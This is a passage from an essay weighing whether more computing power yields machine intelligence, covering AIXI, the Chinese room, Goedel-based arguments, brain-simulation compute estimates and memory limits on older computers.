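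Kurzweil writes in his Edge essay that human-level intelligence requires enough hardware, but that hardware alone is not sufficient. He estimates that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every year. At these rates, after thirty years programmers would be 32 times as productive, and a dollar would buy about a billion times as much computing. If programmers had to write all the software, there would be no intelligent programs for most of that hardware to run.

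Kurzweil expected the programs to come from studying the brain. He thought that within thirty years researchers would have detailed models of its several hundred regions, and noted that Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. With these models as a first stage, a speech recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also mentioned neural networks and other self-organising methods, but warned that they were no easy short cut. Those methods have since produced most of the progress now under debate, without a finished map of the brain.

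Even the claim that hardware is *necessary* is uncertain, because it depends on estimates like Moravec's of how much computation a brain uses. Minsky and Wiley both suspected that a better program might need much less than a brain appears to use.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argues that AI has advanced most through general methods that can use more computation. He says researchers usually work as though the computing power they have will stay the same. If it did, the best way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the task. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and meanwhile computing gets much cheaper. Eventually somebody overtakes the hand-built program with a general method that can use the extra computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

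Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from data replaced programs that looked for edges and other features that people had chosen. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not their own discoveries.

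General methods won in these examples, but people still contributed knowledge to them. Moravec reports that Deep Blue's builders tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters. Vision networks include convolution, which applies the same small detector at every place in an image, and a person had to come up with that idea. Sutton's lesson is persuasive as advice about which ideas to look for, but we can infer much less from it about how many ideas people still need.

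### AIXI, a program that lacks only the computer

If computing helps because it allows more search, the extreme case is a search with no limit at all. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent that works this way in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000). The agent, AIXI, repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, except that some program could generate them. At each turn it does the following:

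1. Find every program that, given the actions so far, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^-*L*, where *L* is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
3. Use the weighted programs to predict the rewards from every possible plan, up to some number of turns ahead.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

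The first two steps come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every explanation that fits the data and favours the simple ones.

Even unlimited computing would not make AI easy without a precise definition of the problem. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that a machine with no limits could play perfect chess by trying every possible sequence of moves, but could not drive a car that way, because nobody has stated precisely what driving well consists of. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of the whole AI problem. If we accept that statement, we already have the program, so premise 4 is true and only the computing is missing.

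No computer can supply it. To complete step 1, AIXI would have to distinguish programs that eventually produce the right output from those that run forever without producing it, and Turing's 1936 work rules out a general method for doing so. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might print the right answer on the next one.

A program can approximate some incomputable quantities as closely as anyone likes by repeatedly improving its guess, although nobody can tell when the guess is close enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the standard version of AIXI can't be approximated even in this way. One reason is that when the estimated values of two actions keep getting closer, no finite calculation may be able to show whether they are exactly equal. The guesses do converge with a revised definition of long-term value and an agent that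 settles for an action very close to the best, so more computing can then bring a machine closer to the ideal.

More computing may produce more intelligence only extremely slowly. Hutter also designed a version that a computer can run, which on each turn tries every program up to *l* bits long for a time *t* and uses the best one. Each turn takes time proportional to *t* × 2^*l*. If each program gets one second and the limit is 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, a single turn takes roughly 4 × 10^22 years. As with Pinker's search through every theory, a computer a thousand times faster could add only ten bits to the limit in the same time.

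Any practical approximation of AIXI has to simplify it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced the set of all programs with simple models that predict the next bit from recent bits, and sampled possible futures instead of considering them all. The agent ran on an ordinary workstation with two four-core processors. Starting without the rules, it learned small tasks such as mazes, noughts and crosses, and a version of poker with three cards. Its performance approached the best possible as it got more experience and sampled more futures. In one task, the agent had to listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors, and near-perfect play required 25,000 samples and 10.6 seconds per move. Poker needed only 0.1 seconds per move, but five million turns of experience.

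These problems are tiny, but they show that a fixed method can produce better behaviour when it gets more computation. People first had to find the sampling method and models that need little computation.

Training neural networks is another way to approach Solomonoff's ideal predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran each for a limited number of steps, and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what large networks learned carried over to other tasks. The largest networks matched the best possible predictor on a simpler kind of data for which that predictor is known. In theory, longer programs, more steps and more data would bring a network ever closer to Solomonoff's ideal, but only if the network can represent the ideal predictor and training can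 find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the same approach and similarly requires that training work well enough.

Even with unlimited computing, someone would have to choose the language in which programs are written. The weights depend on the length of the programs, which varies with the language. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a choice of weights that makes AIXI strongly believe it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary pattern of behaviour. AIXI may then never try anything else, and so never find out that the belief is false. The remedy is a rule that makes the agent explore, and extra computation cannot replace that rule.

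### Somebody still has to invent the method

A natural objection is that people invented the training loop, the chess search and the substitutes for AIXI that need less computing, so the intelligence still comes from human ideas and hardware still adds only speed.

The first half of this is right, and Kurzweil already concedes it when he writes "not sufficient". But the second half doesn't follow. Once people have a method that can use more computation, they can run it on a larger machine and get a better program without learning anything new about intelligence. Grau-Moya and colleagues did not need a new theory of prediction for each larger network. In practice people use the extra power to search longer or to train a larger model, so they get a different program rather than the same one sooner.

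Faster computers also help people invent methods. Turing's experimenter has to try one child machine after another, and each trial takes computation. Moravec mentions programs that could find objects in clutter but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. He remarks that research careers are too short, and computer memories too small, for much more elaborate experiments. At 10,000 MIPS, the same run would take under four seconds, so a researcher could reject a thousand bad ideas in the time that one used to take.

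Computers have recently begun to do some of the inventing too. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have improved chip circuits and found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. They say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

None of this guarantees that intelligence grows as fast as computing. Genewein and colleagues do not specify how ability depends on computation. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, exponential growth in computing will produce only linear growth in ability.

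## The view that a mind is not something a sequential computer can run

People who think faster hardware brings intelligence and people who think it adds only speed disagree mainly about where good programs come from. Both sides usually assume that an ordinary computer could run a program that does what a human mind does. Several philosophers and scientists deny this. If they are right, neither the reference PC nor any of its successors could match a mind, even with unlimited time and memory.

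People hold this view for different reasons. The philosopher John Searle accepted that a program might behave just like a person, but thought it would understand nothing. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no program can match human mathematicians. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman and the cognitive scientist Dean Petters think Turing machines are a poor model of a mind. A simpler objection is that a brain does billions of things at once, while a single processor does one thing after another.

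### The Chinese room is a very slow computer

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a program that converses in written Chinese so well that nobody can tell it from a Chinese speaker. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English version of the program, pencils, paper and filing cabinets. When people push Chinese characters under the door, he follows the instructions step by step and pushes other characters out. The people outside get sensible answers, but the man doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it only does what the man does.

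The man does the same job as the clerk to whom Turing compared a computer, so Searle needs step 1 of the equivalence argument, that a very different and much slower machine can run the same program. He also needs something like step 2, because if understanding depended on speed, we could infer nothing about a fast computer from a slow man's failure to understand.

The man would be extremely slow. The 15-million-parameter story model that ran on the Pentium II needs about 30 million multiplications and additions per token. If each one took him ten seconds and he never slept, he would take about nine and a half years to produce one token. With a billion parameters, which is still small for a model that holds a conversation, he would take over 600 years per token.

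Paul and Patricia Churchland based a reply on this slowness in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They imagined somebody who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves and tests the idea by waving a magnet in a dark room. The moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark because visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times per second, and nobody can wave a magnet that fast. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt the theory of light. Similarly, we may fail to notice any understanding in the Chinese room because the man works far too slowly for us to recognise it. Searle answered that physics explains how electromagnetic waves produce light, whereas symbols have no comparable causal powers at any speed.

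A person who gives the slowness reply may mean only that our intuitions are unreliable here. Perhaps the room does understand Chinese, at a rate of one word per lifetime, and we find this absurd because we have never met anything like it. This is compatible with step 2. But the person may instead mean that a process has to run at a certain speed to count as thinking, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in the essay *Fast Thinking*. Anyone who means this rejects step 2 and can no longer argue that a Pentium II, given enough time, would be as intelligent as a new machine.

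Searle's critics also reply that the man is only the processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese. If anything understands, it is the whole system of man, rules and stored working. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the working in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. But nobody could memorise billions of numbers and keep track of calculations on them, and it is hard to know what a man who could would be like, or whether he would be aware of everything going on in his head. This reply seems stronger than the one about slowness, but it only shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow and gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

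The example does not depend on doing one thing at a time either. In *The Game*, a 1961 short story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a stadium full of people act as switches and memory cells, working in parallel to translate a sentence from Portuguese, a language none of them knows. Dneprov's character draws much the same conclusion as Searle.

Searle thought that the brain is itself a machine, and that understanding depends on its particular physical and chemical properties. On his view, a faster chip is no closer to understanding than a slower one, though a machine built quite differently might understand. He set no limit on how intelligently a program could behave. So even if he was right, more computing power might still produce machines that solve harder problems, prove more theorems and win more arguments.

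### Gödel's theorem and knowing your own consistency

Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that there is a limit to what machines can do. He based his argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Because the rules are mechanical, a computer can print out a system's theorems one after another. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to take any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and construct a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which is the opposite of G. So a consistent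 system cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

Lucas argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that a certain mathematician can.
2. The machine's output is that of a formal system, which has its own statement G.
3. If the system is consistent, the machine can never prove G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
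5. So the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, and the machine was not a match after all.

The same steps apply to every digital computer, whatever its speed or number of processors. If they worked, growth in computing power could never produce a machine with all the abilities of a mathematician.

The problem is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning proves only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't prove it. But the mathematician seems unable to know it either. By step 1, the system covers everything the mathematician can prove, so knowing that it is consistent means knowing that one's own mathematical reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

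People don't generally know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that they led to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960, to an earlier version of the argument. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are, in which case a mathematician couldn't write down the right formal system and so couldn't construct its G.

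Penrose replied that individual mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that they know their settled conclusions are sound. But this kind of self-knowledge leads to a contradiction for anyone, machine or not. Consider the sentence "I will never firmly believe this sentence", and suppose you know that all your firm beliefs are true. If you firmly believed the sentence, it would be false, so you will never firmly believe it. But then the sentence is true, and you have just worked that out, so you do firmly believe it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in a 1995 review of Penrose's second book that the contradiction comes from assuming that we know we are sound, not from assuming that we are machines.

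Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He preferred the first possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule out the second.

Whether a brain does something that no Turing machine can do remains an open question. Copeland, in *The Broad Conception of Computation*, rejects the common belief that Turing set a limit on what every possible machine can compute. The Church–Turing thesis concerns step-by-step methods, and a machine might use a physical process that no such method can reproduce. Penrose thinks the brain does this, and he expects a future theory of quantum gravity to explain how. If he is right, step 1 of the equivalence argument holds only for computers of the present kind, and a new machine built on the same physics as the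 brain could do things that a Pentium II could not do in any length of time. New hardware would then add more than speed, but nobody has yet found such a process in the brain.

### Many processes in a changing world

Sloman and Petters object that Turing machines leave out most of what we want to know about minds, but they do not claim that minds compute anything a Turing machine cannot.

A Turing machine gets its whole input at the start, works alone, and prints an answer if it finishes. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, call this input-output computation and compare it to the early days of computing, when people handed in a stack of punched cards and later collected a printout. Most modern systems don't work like this. An operating system, for example, runs indefinitely, switches between many programs, and must respond when somebody presses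 a key.

Petters and Jung list seven ways a system can differ from a Turing machine. It can interact with the world while it works, run several processes at once, continue indefinitely, operate in real time, take in richer input such as sensor readings, make truly random choices, or examine its own processing. They argue that each of these increases expressive power, their term for the processes and structures that one can describe in a given kind of computation.

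One example offered for this view concerns how a model gets its data. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows the model separate pictures in random order, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. An animal's actions do change what it senses, as when it turns its head, and what it senses then affects what it does next. A model that only ever receives pictures in random order can't represent this loop, however well it labels them.

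Sloman (1996) argues in *Beyond Turing Equivalence* that if "computation" means whatever a Turing machine can generate, the word covers far too much to explain intelligence. Many computations involve nothing mental, and some are only abstract structures, like the full list of steps in a multiplication, which exists on paper without anything happening. To explain a mind, we need to know what its parts are and how they affect one another over time. Sloman returned to this in *The irrelevance of Turing machines to artificial intelligence* (2002), where he traces computers back to two older traditions, one of developing machines that control physical processes and one of developing machines that operate on abstract things such as numbers. Turing machines belong to the second tradition, but an animal's brain also controls a body.

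This argument is persuasive as a point about explanation. Somebody who learns that a mind can run on a universal machine has learned very little about minds, since a spreadsheet can run on one too. Petters and Jung compare input-output computation to bricks. All kinds of bricks may be equally good for building, but that doesn't make all houses equivalent, and an expert on bricks doesn't necessarily know how to design a house.

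It has much less bearing on what is possible. Petters and Jung acknowledge that none of the seven differences lets a system compute a function that a Turing machine can't. They add in a footnote that the two kinds of system compute within polynomial time of each other, which means that the slowdown grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the job, such as its square or cube. That is enough for the equivalence argument. The old PC is not an input-output machine either. It has a keyboard, a clock and a network connection, and its operating system switches between programs. A new PC has the same features, so they give it no advantage in kind.

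But interaction complicates the idea that an old machine does the same thing more slowly. Suppose a program controls a robot arm that catches a ball. If the computer is slow enough, the ball lands before the arm moves. The camera then shows a ball on the floor, so the program receives different input and is no longer performing the same computation at a lower speed. To preserve the computation, somebody would have to slow the world down too, for example by simulating the ball and the room on the same computer.

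Petters and Jung think their distinction also defeats Searle's argument, because it applies only to input-output computation and some kinds of interactive computation. This part is less convincing. The man in Searle's room could receive new notes while working, watch a clock, and follow rules for checking his own calculations. If he understands nothing without these additions, it isn't obvious why they would give him understanding.

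### One processor doing the work of many

A single processor can imitate any number of parallel processors by updating them in turn, as long as it stores the state they were all in before each round of updates. So the fact that the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at the same time does not show that a sequential computer could never do what a brain does, though people sometimes take it to.

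Suppose there are two processors, A and B, each holding one number. At every step, each takes the number that the other held. If A starts with 0 and B with 1, then after one step A has 1 and B has 0. A careless imitation would update A first, giving it 1, and then set B to A's number, which is now also 1. Both would end up with 1, which is wrong. The solution is to keep a copy of the old numbers:

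1. Save a copy of the current state of every processor.
2. Work out the next state of processor 1, using only the saved copy.
3. Do the same for each of the others.
4. When all the new states are ready, save them as the new copy, and start the next step.

With *p* processors, each round takes *p* updates, so imitating *t* steps takes about *p* × *t* updates, plus some time for copying and bookkeeping. It also takes memory for two sets of states. For 1,000 processors and a million steps, that comes to a billion updates. The imitation is slow, but it produces exactly the same states as the original. (The reverse is harder, because some jobs don't split up among processors at all.)

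Neurons have no common clock, so a simulator has to divide time into short steps. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 milliseconds as a typical length. Processing neurons one at a time within a step does not affect the result if no signal arrives in the same step it was sent. Real signals take time to travel, and in the brain model in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), messages between different parts of the simulation are delayed by at least one step and by about 76 steps on average.

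A digital computer also has to round off quantities that vary continuously, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The rounding errors can build up until the simulation behaves differently from the particular brain it was copied from. But a brain's own responses also vary from one occasion to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed accepting errors smaller than this natural variation. A simulation that met this standard might not predict what you will say tomorrow, but its behavior would differ from yours no more than your own would vary if you could live the day twice.

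Large brain simulations already imitate neurons sequentially. Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on 11.2 million processor cores, so each core handled about 7,700 neurons on average. A core that can simulate 7,700 neurons in turn could simulate all 86 billion, given enough time and memory.

*p* × *t* often overstates the computation needed, because a simulator can skip inactive neurons. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus typically show average rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second. In a simulation with 10,000 steps per second, a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 9,999 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues think that calculating only when spikes occur can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once.

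### A second of thought on the Pentium II

To see how long the old PC would take, we need an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives a widely used one. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

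A synapse is a connection through which one neuron affects another. Carlsmith estimates that between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to process each spike, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s corresponds to 10^14 synapses that each receive about one spike per second, at 10 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

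At its maximum speed of 3.5 × 10^8 FLOP/s, the Pentium II would take about 33 days to compute one second of thought. A one-minute conversation would take almost five and a half years. At the speed the PC actually reached when running the small story model, one second of thought would take about a year.

More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s, depending on how much detail the model includes. If a human neuron needs as much computation, simulating a whole human brain takes between 2.6 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is higher than Carlsmith's central figure, partly because Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much it takes to simulate the neurons themselves, which an efficient program might not need to do.

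| Estimate | FLOP/s | Time per second of thought on the Pentium II |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 8 hours |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 33 days |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 9 years |
| Mouse neuron costs from Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up | 2.6 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 2 to 31 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, highest | 10^30 | 90 trillion years |

The last row comes from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated that a simulation might need anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail it had to include. Nobody has settled the question since, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". Even the highest figure would mean an extremely long wait, but it wouldn't make the task impossible in the sense that matters to step 1.

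The program would also need about 100 terabytes to store its data, at one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. That is about 750,000 times the PC's memory. The figure is probably too low, because estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain go up to 10^15, and a simulator has to record what each synapse connects to as well as its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. At that rate, a human brain would take between 1,300 and 2,600 terabytes.

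### What the largest brain simulations have done

Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. An earlier one covered only the cerebellum, the part at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated its 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time. They compared the firing rates of resting cells with experimental data. One type of cell fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals. They then tested a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene.

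Lu and colleagues then simulated a whole brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. If one of those GPUs had enough memory for the whole model, it would take about 11 to 19 days to simulate each second by the *p* × *t* rule, or a little less because it wouldn't have to wait for messages from other GPUs.

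Lu and colleagues also compared their model with brain scans of people who were judging pictures. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, where 1 is a perfect match. The model also predicted people's emotional ratings of the pictures moderately well, with a correlation of 0.655. But Lu and colleagues had adjusted the model to fit scans from this kind of task, so the close match is partly a result of that. The scans also measure slow changes in blood flow, averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model could match the averages while getting the individual neurons wrong.

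In 2025 another group simulated the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, the successor to the K computer. The simulation was smaller than the human-scale models, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it modeled each neuron in much more detail. It ran on 145,728 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues described in September 2026, has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the model by Lu and colleagues. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its work divides very well among nodes, since quadrupling their number from 4,608 made it about 3.8 times as fast. It sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is many times Carlsmith's central figure but only about 1 per cent of the nodes' theoretical maximum, because processing spikes takes little arithmetic but a lot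 of fetching from scattered places in memory. A computer's speed in FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how large a brain it can simulate.

Feng and colleagues plotted the activity of 5,638 of the model's neurons under normal and epileptic conditions. Some groups of neurons fired in irregular clusters in the epileptic version, while firing was steadier in the normal version. This is the kind of difference one would hope to see, but the plot only compares two versions of the model with each other and covers a tiny fraction of the neurons.

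The model's synapses are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to simulate a mind. Brain scans determine roughly how strongly different regions connect, but within those limits the program chooses individual connections at random. The connections never change, so the model can't learn. Because they are random, the simulator doesn't need to store them. It can regenerate them from a short number whenever a neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. If memories depend on which synapses have become stronger or weaker, nobody could do this with a real person's brain, because those details would have to be recorded one by one.

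No one has mapped the connections of a whole human brain. The largest piece that researchers have mapped in enough detail to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked the computer's tracing of only 104 of them. All the human-scale simulations therefore have as many neurons as a human brain but don't reproduce the wiring of any actual brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe them as feasibility studies.

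The best evidence that wiring plus computation can reproduce what a brain does comes from much smaller animals. Researchers have a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Models based on it have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. If each fly neuron needs as much computation and memory as a mouse neuron, the Pentium II would simulate a fly's brain at a tolerable speed, taking between 2 and 27 minutes for each second of brain activity and using 2 to 4 gigabytes of memory.

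### What a faithful simulation would settle

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a model that only gives the same outputs as a brain from one that gives them for the same reasons, because its parts affect one another as the brain's parts do. They compare the first kind to a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may imitate the writer's style well, but it will probably make something up when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. A faithful simulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory or report that it was missing.

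If somebody built a faithful simulation of a mathematician, and it talked, learned and proved theorems as well as the original, that would be strong evidence against Penrose, since an ordinary computer would be doing the kind of thinking that he believes requires special physics. The first step of the equivalence argument would then be true of minds as well as programs that people have written, because anyone could in principle copy the simulation's data to a roomful of disks and have the Pentium II work through it one neuron at a time.

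Searle said that nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave us wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a model of consciousness to be conscious. But simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated calculator really adds, because adding consists of getting from the right inputs to the right outputs in the right way. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more like rain or addition, and measuring the simulation wouldn't settle it.

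The simulation wouldn't explain the mind either, at least not immediately. Its makers would have copied 10^14 connections without knowing what most of them were for, which is the situation Sloman warns about. But they could find out much more easily, because they could stop the simulation, change one connection and run it again from the same point.

They also would not have found out how much computing intelligence needs, because a faithful simulation gives only an upper limit. Minsky and Wiley could still say that a better program would need a small fraction of that computing, and they could now use the simulation to look for one.

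Copying a brain would be a way to get an intelligent program without understanding intelligence, but the main obstacle at present is a lack of data about real brains, not a lack of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a cluster on the scale of the largest AI data centres could run a moderately detailed human brain model, provided that connections between chips didn't slow it down too much. Faster computers help indirectly with collecting the data, because AI programs now trace neurons through microscope images far more cheaply than people can, but somebody still has to preserve, slice and photograph the brain.

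A failed simulation would be harder to interpret. If a model with the right wiring produced only noise, Penrose could say that it lacked the brain's non-computable physics, but it might also lack something ordinary. Most models omit the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and the non-neuronal cells that surround them. Many also omit the body, which supplies hormones as well as sensations. Researchers would have to add these one at a time, using more computation each time, before anyone had good reason to attribute the failure to the limits of computers.

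## Whether memory and instruction sets break the equivalence

The equivalence argument depends on the old computer having as much time and memory as it needs. Waiting longer gives a program more time but not more memory. An old processor also lacks some of the instructions that newer programs use. If either shortage stops a program from running at all, new hardware adds the ability to run it, as well as speed.

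### When the memory is full

A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in 2^*n* different states, since each bit can be 0 or 1. Three bits give eight states. Suppose somebody types four binary digits into a three-bit machine, one at a time, and the machine then has to type them back. There are 16 possible sequences, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it does the same thing in both cases, so at least one of its answers is wrong. A fourth bit would fix the problem, but a faster processor would not.

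So no real computer is a universal machine in Turing's sense, and step 1 of the equivalence argument is false for an old computer as originally sold.

If a finite machine runs for more than 2^*n* steps without any input, it must repeat a state, and because each state determines the next, it then loops forever. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people can therefore prove things about finite machines that they can't prove about Turing machines. For example, a program still running after 2^*n* steps will never stop. But this has no practical use for the reference PC, whose number of states has over 300 million digits. For that machine, the question is whether a program and its working data fit in memory.

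Turing measured storage in sheets of paper. A hundred sheets, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, hold as much as three Manchester computers, so one such computer, at 165,000 bits, holds about 33 sheets. The 10^9 bits he expected to be enough for the imitation game would fill about 200,000 sheets. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he thought the shortage was likely to be in storage rather than speed, and asked for "at least" a hundred times the Manchester machine's storage, a minimum far below 10^9 bits.

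As an alternative, he also mentioned finding better ways to store information, so that a machine of the same size could hold more.

### Disks and tape

The Manchester computer already had a small fast memory and a large slow one. Turing listed eight electronic tubes holding 1,280 bits each and a rotating drum with 64 magnetic tracks holding 2,560 bits each, so the drum held about 94 per cent of the total. Programs copied what they needed from the drum into the tubes and worked on it there.

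Any computer with a disk drive can do the same:

1. Divide the data into blocks that are small enough to fit in memory.
2. Load the block that the program needs next.
3. Work on it, and write any changes back to the disk.
4. Go back to step 2.

The disk now serves as the Turing machine's tape. When it is full, the program can stop and prompt somebody to insert another one. With this addition, step 1 is true again.

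How much a disk slows a program down depends on the order in which the program needs its data. A language model goes through its parameters in the same order for every token, so the disk can read one long file from beginning to end. A program that reads its data in an unpredictable order slows down far more, because the disk has to keep moving to new positions. A 1998 disk took about ten milliseconds to reach a new position, or 3.5 million ticks of the reference PC's clock. A program that normally fetches something from memory every ten ticks would run about 350,000 times slower if it had to go to the disk each time.

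### Bigger memories hold more complicated programs

The equivalence argument shows that a new processor adds only speed. It doesn't show this about memory, because a machine without enough room to store a program can't run it at all, even slowly. Adding disks solves this problem, but disks are hardware too. Anyone who says that the computers of 1998 could have run today's models has to add storage to them first, and is then comparing old and new processors that both have new storage.

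So a machine with more memory can hold more complex programs. With *n* bits, it can hold any one of at most 2^*n* programs. A clever programmer can often make a program shorter, but there are too few short programs for this to work in general. No compression method can shorten even one in a thousand of all *n*-bit sequences by more than ten bits. Useful programs are not random sequences, so they compress much better than this, but nobody knows how far an intelligent one would compress. Minsky guessed that a person's knowledge would fit on a CD-ROM, while a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain would need hundreds of thousands of times the PC's memory.

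In today's AI, nearly all of this complexity is in the parameters. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* guesses that 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of machine code would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer, the design behind modern language models. The same few hundred lines of C can run a model with 260,000 parameters or one with a billion. People mostly use extra memory to store more learned parameters.

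Programmers can also store each parameter more compactly. Models often use 32 bits per parameter, and at that size the reference PC's memory holds at most 34 million of them. EXO Labs hopes to use a design called BitNet, in which every parameter is −1, 0 or 1. Each parameter then takes only about 1.58 bits, so the same memory could hold up to 680 million. The processor also wouldn't need to multiply by the parameters, because it could subtract for −1, skip for 0 and add for 1. But an existing model converted this way can't be expected to behave the same, so programmers have to train a new one, and each of its parameters carries less information.

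### Working things out again instead of storing them

When no storage can be added, a program can still save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. For half a century, mathematicians knew how to save only a little this way. A computation of *t* steps can write to at most about *t* places in memory. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that *t* / log *t* places are always enough. For a trillion steps, that is still about 25 billion places.

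Ryan Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that any computation of *t* steps on a multitape Turing machine can be redone with about √(*t* log *t*) cells of memory, far fewer than earlier proofs required. For a trillion steps, this is about six million cells, ignoring a constant factor. Williams found the result very surprising, because researchers had commonly believed that no such saving was possible.

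A multitape Turing machine has several tapes, each with its own head, which moves at most one cell per step. In *b* steps a head can therefore visit only about *b* neighbouring cells, and the proof depends on this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Divide the *t* steps into blocks of *b* steps, and divide each tape into segments of *b* cells.
2. To find out how the last block ends, first find out what a few earlier blocks left behind. One is the block just before it, which gives the state of the machine and the positions of the heads. The others are the blocks in which each head last visited the segment it is now on.
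3. Do the same for each of those blocks, and continue back to the start.

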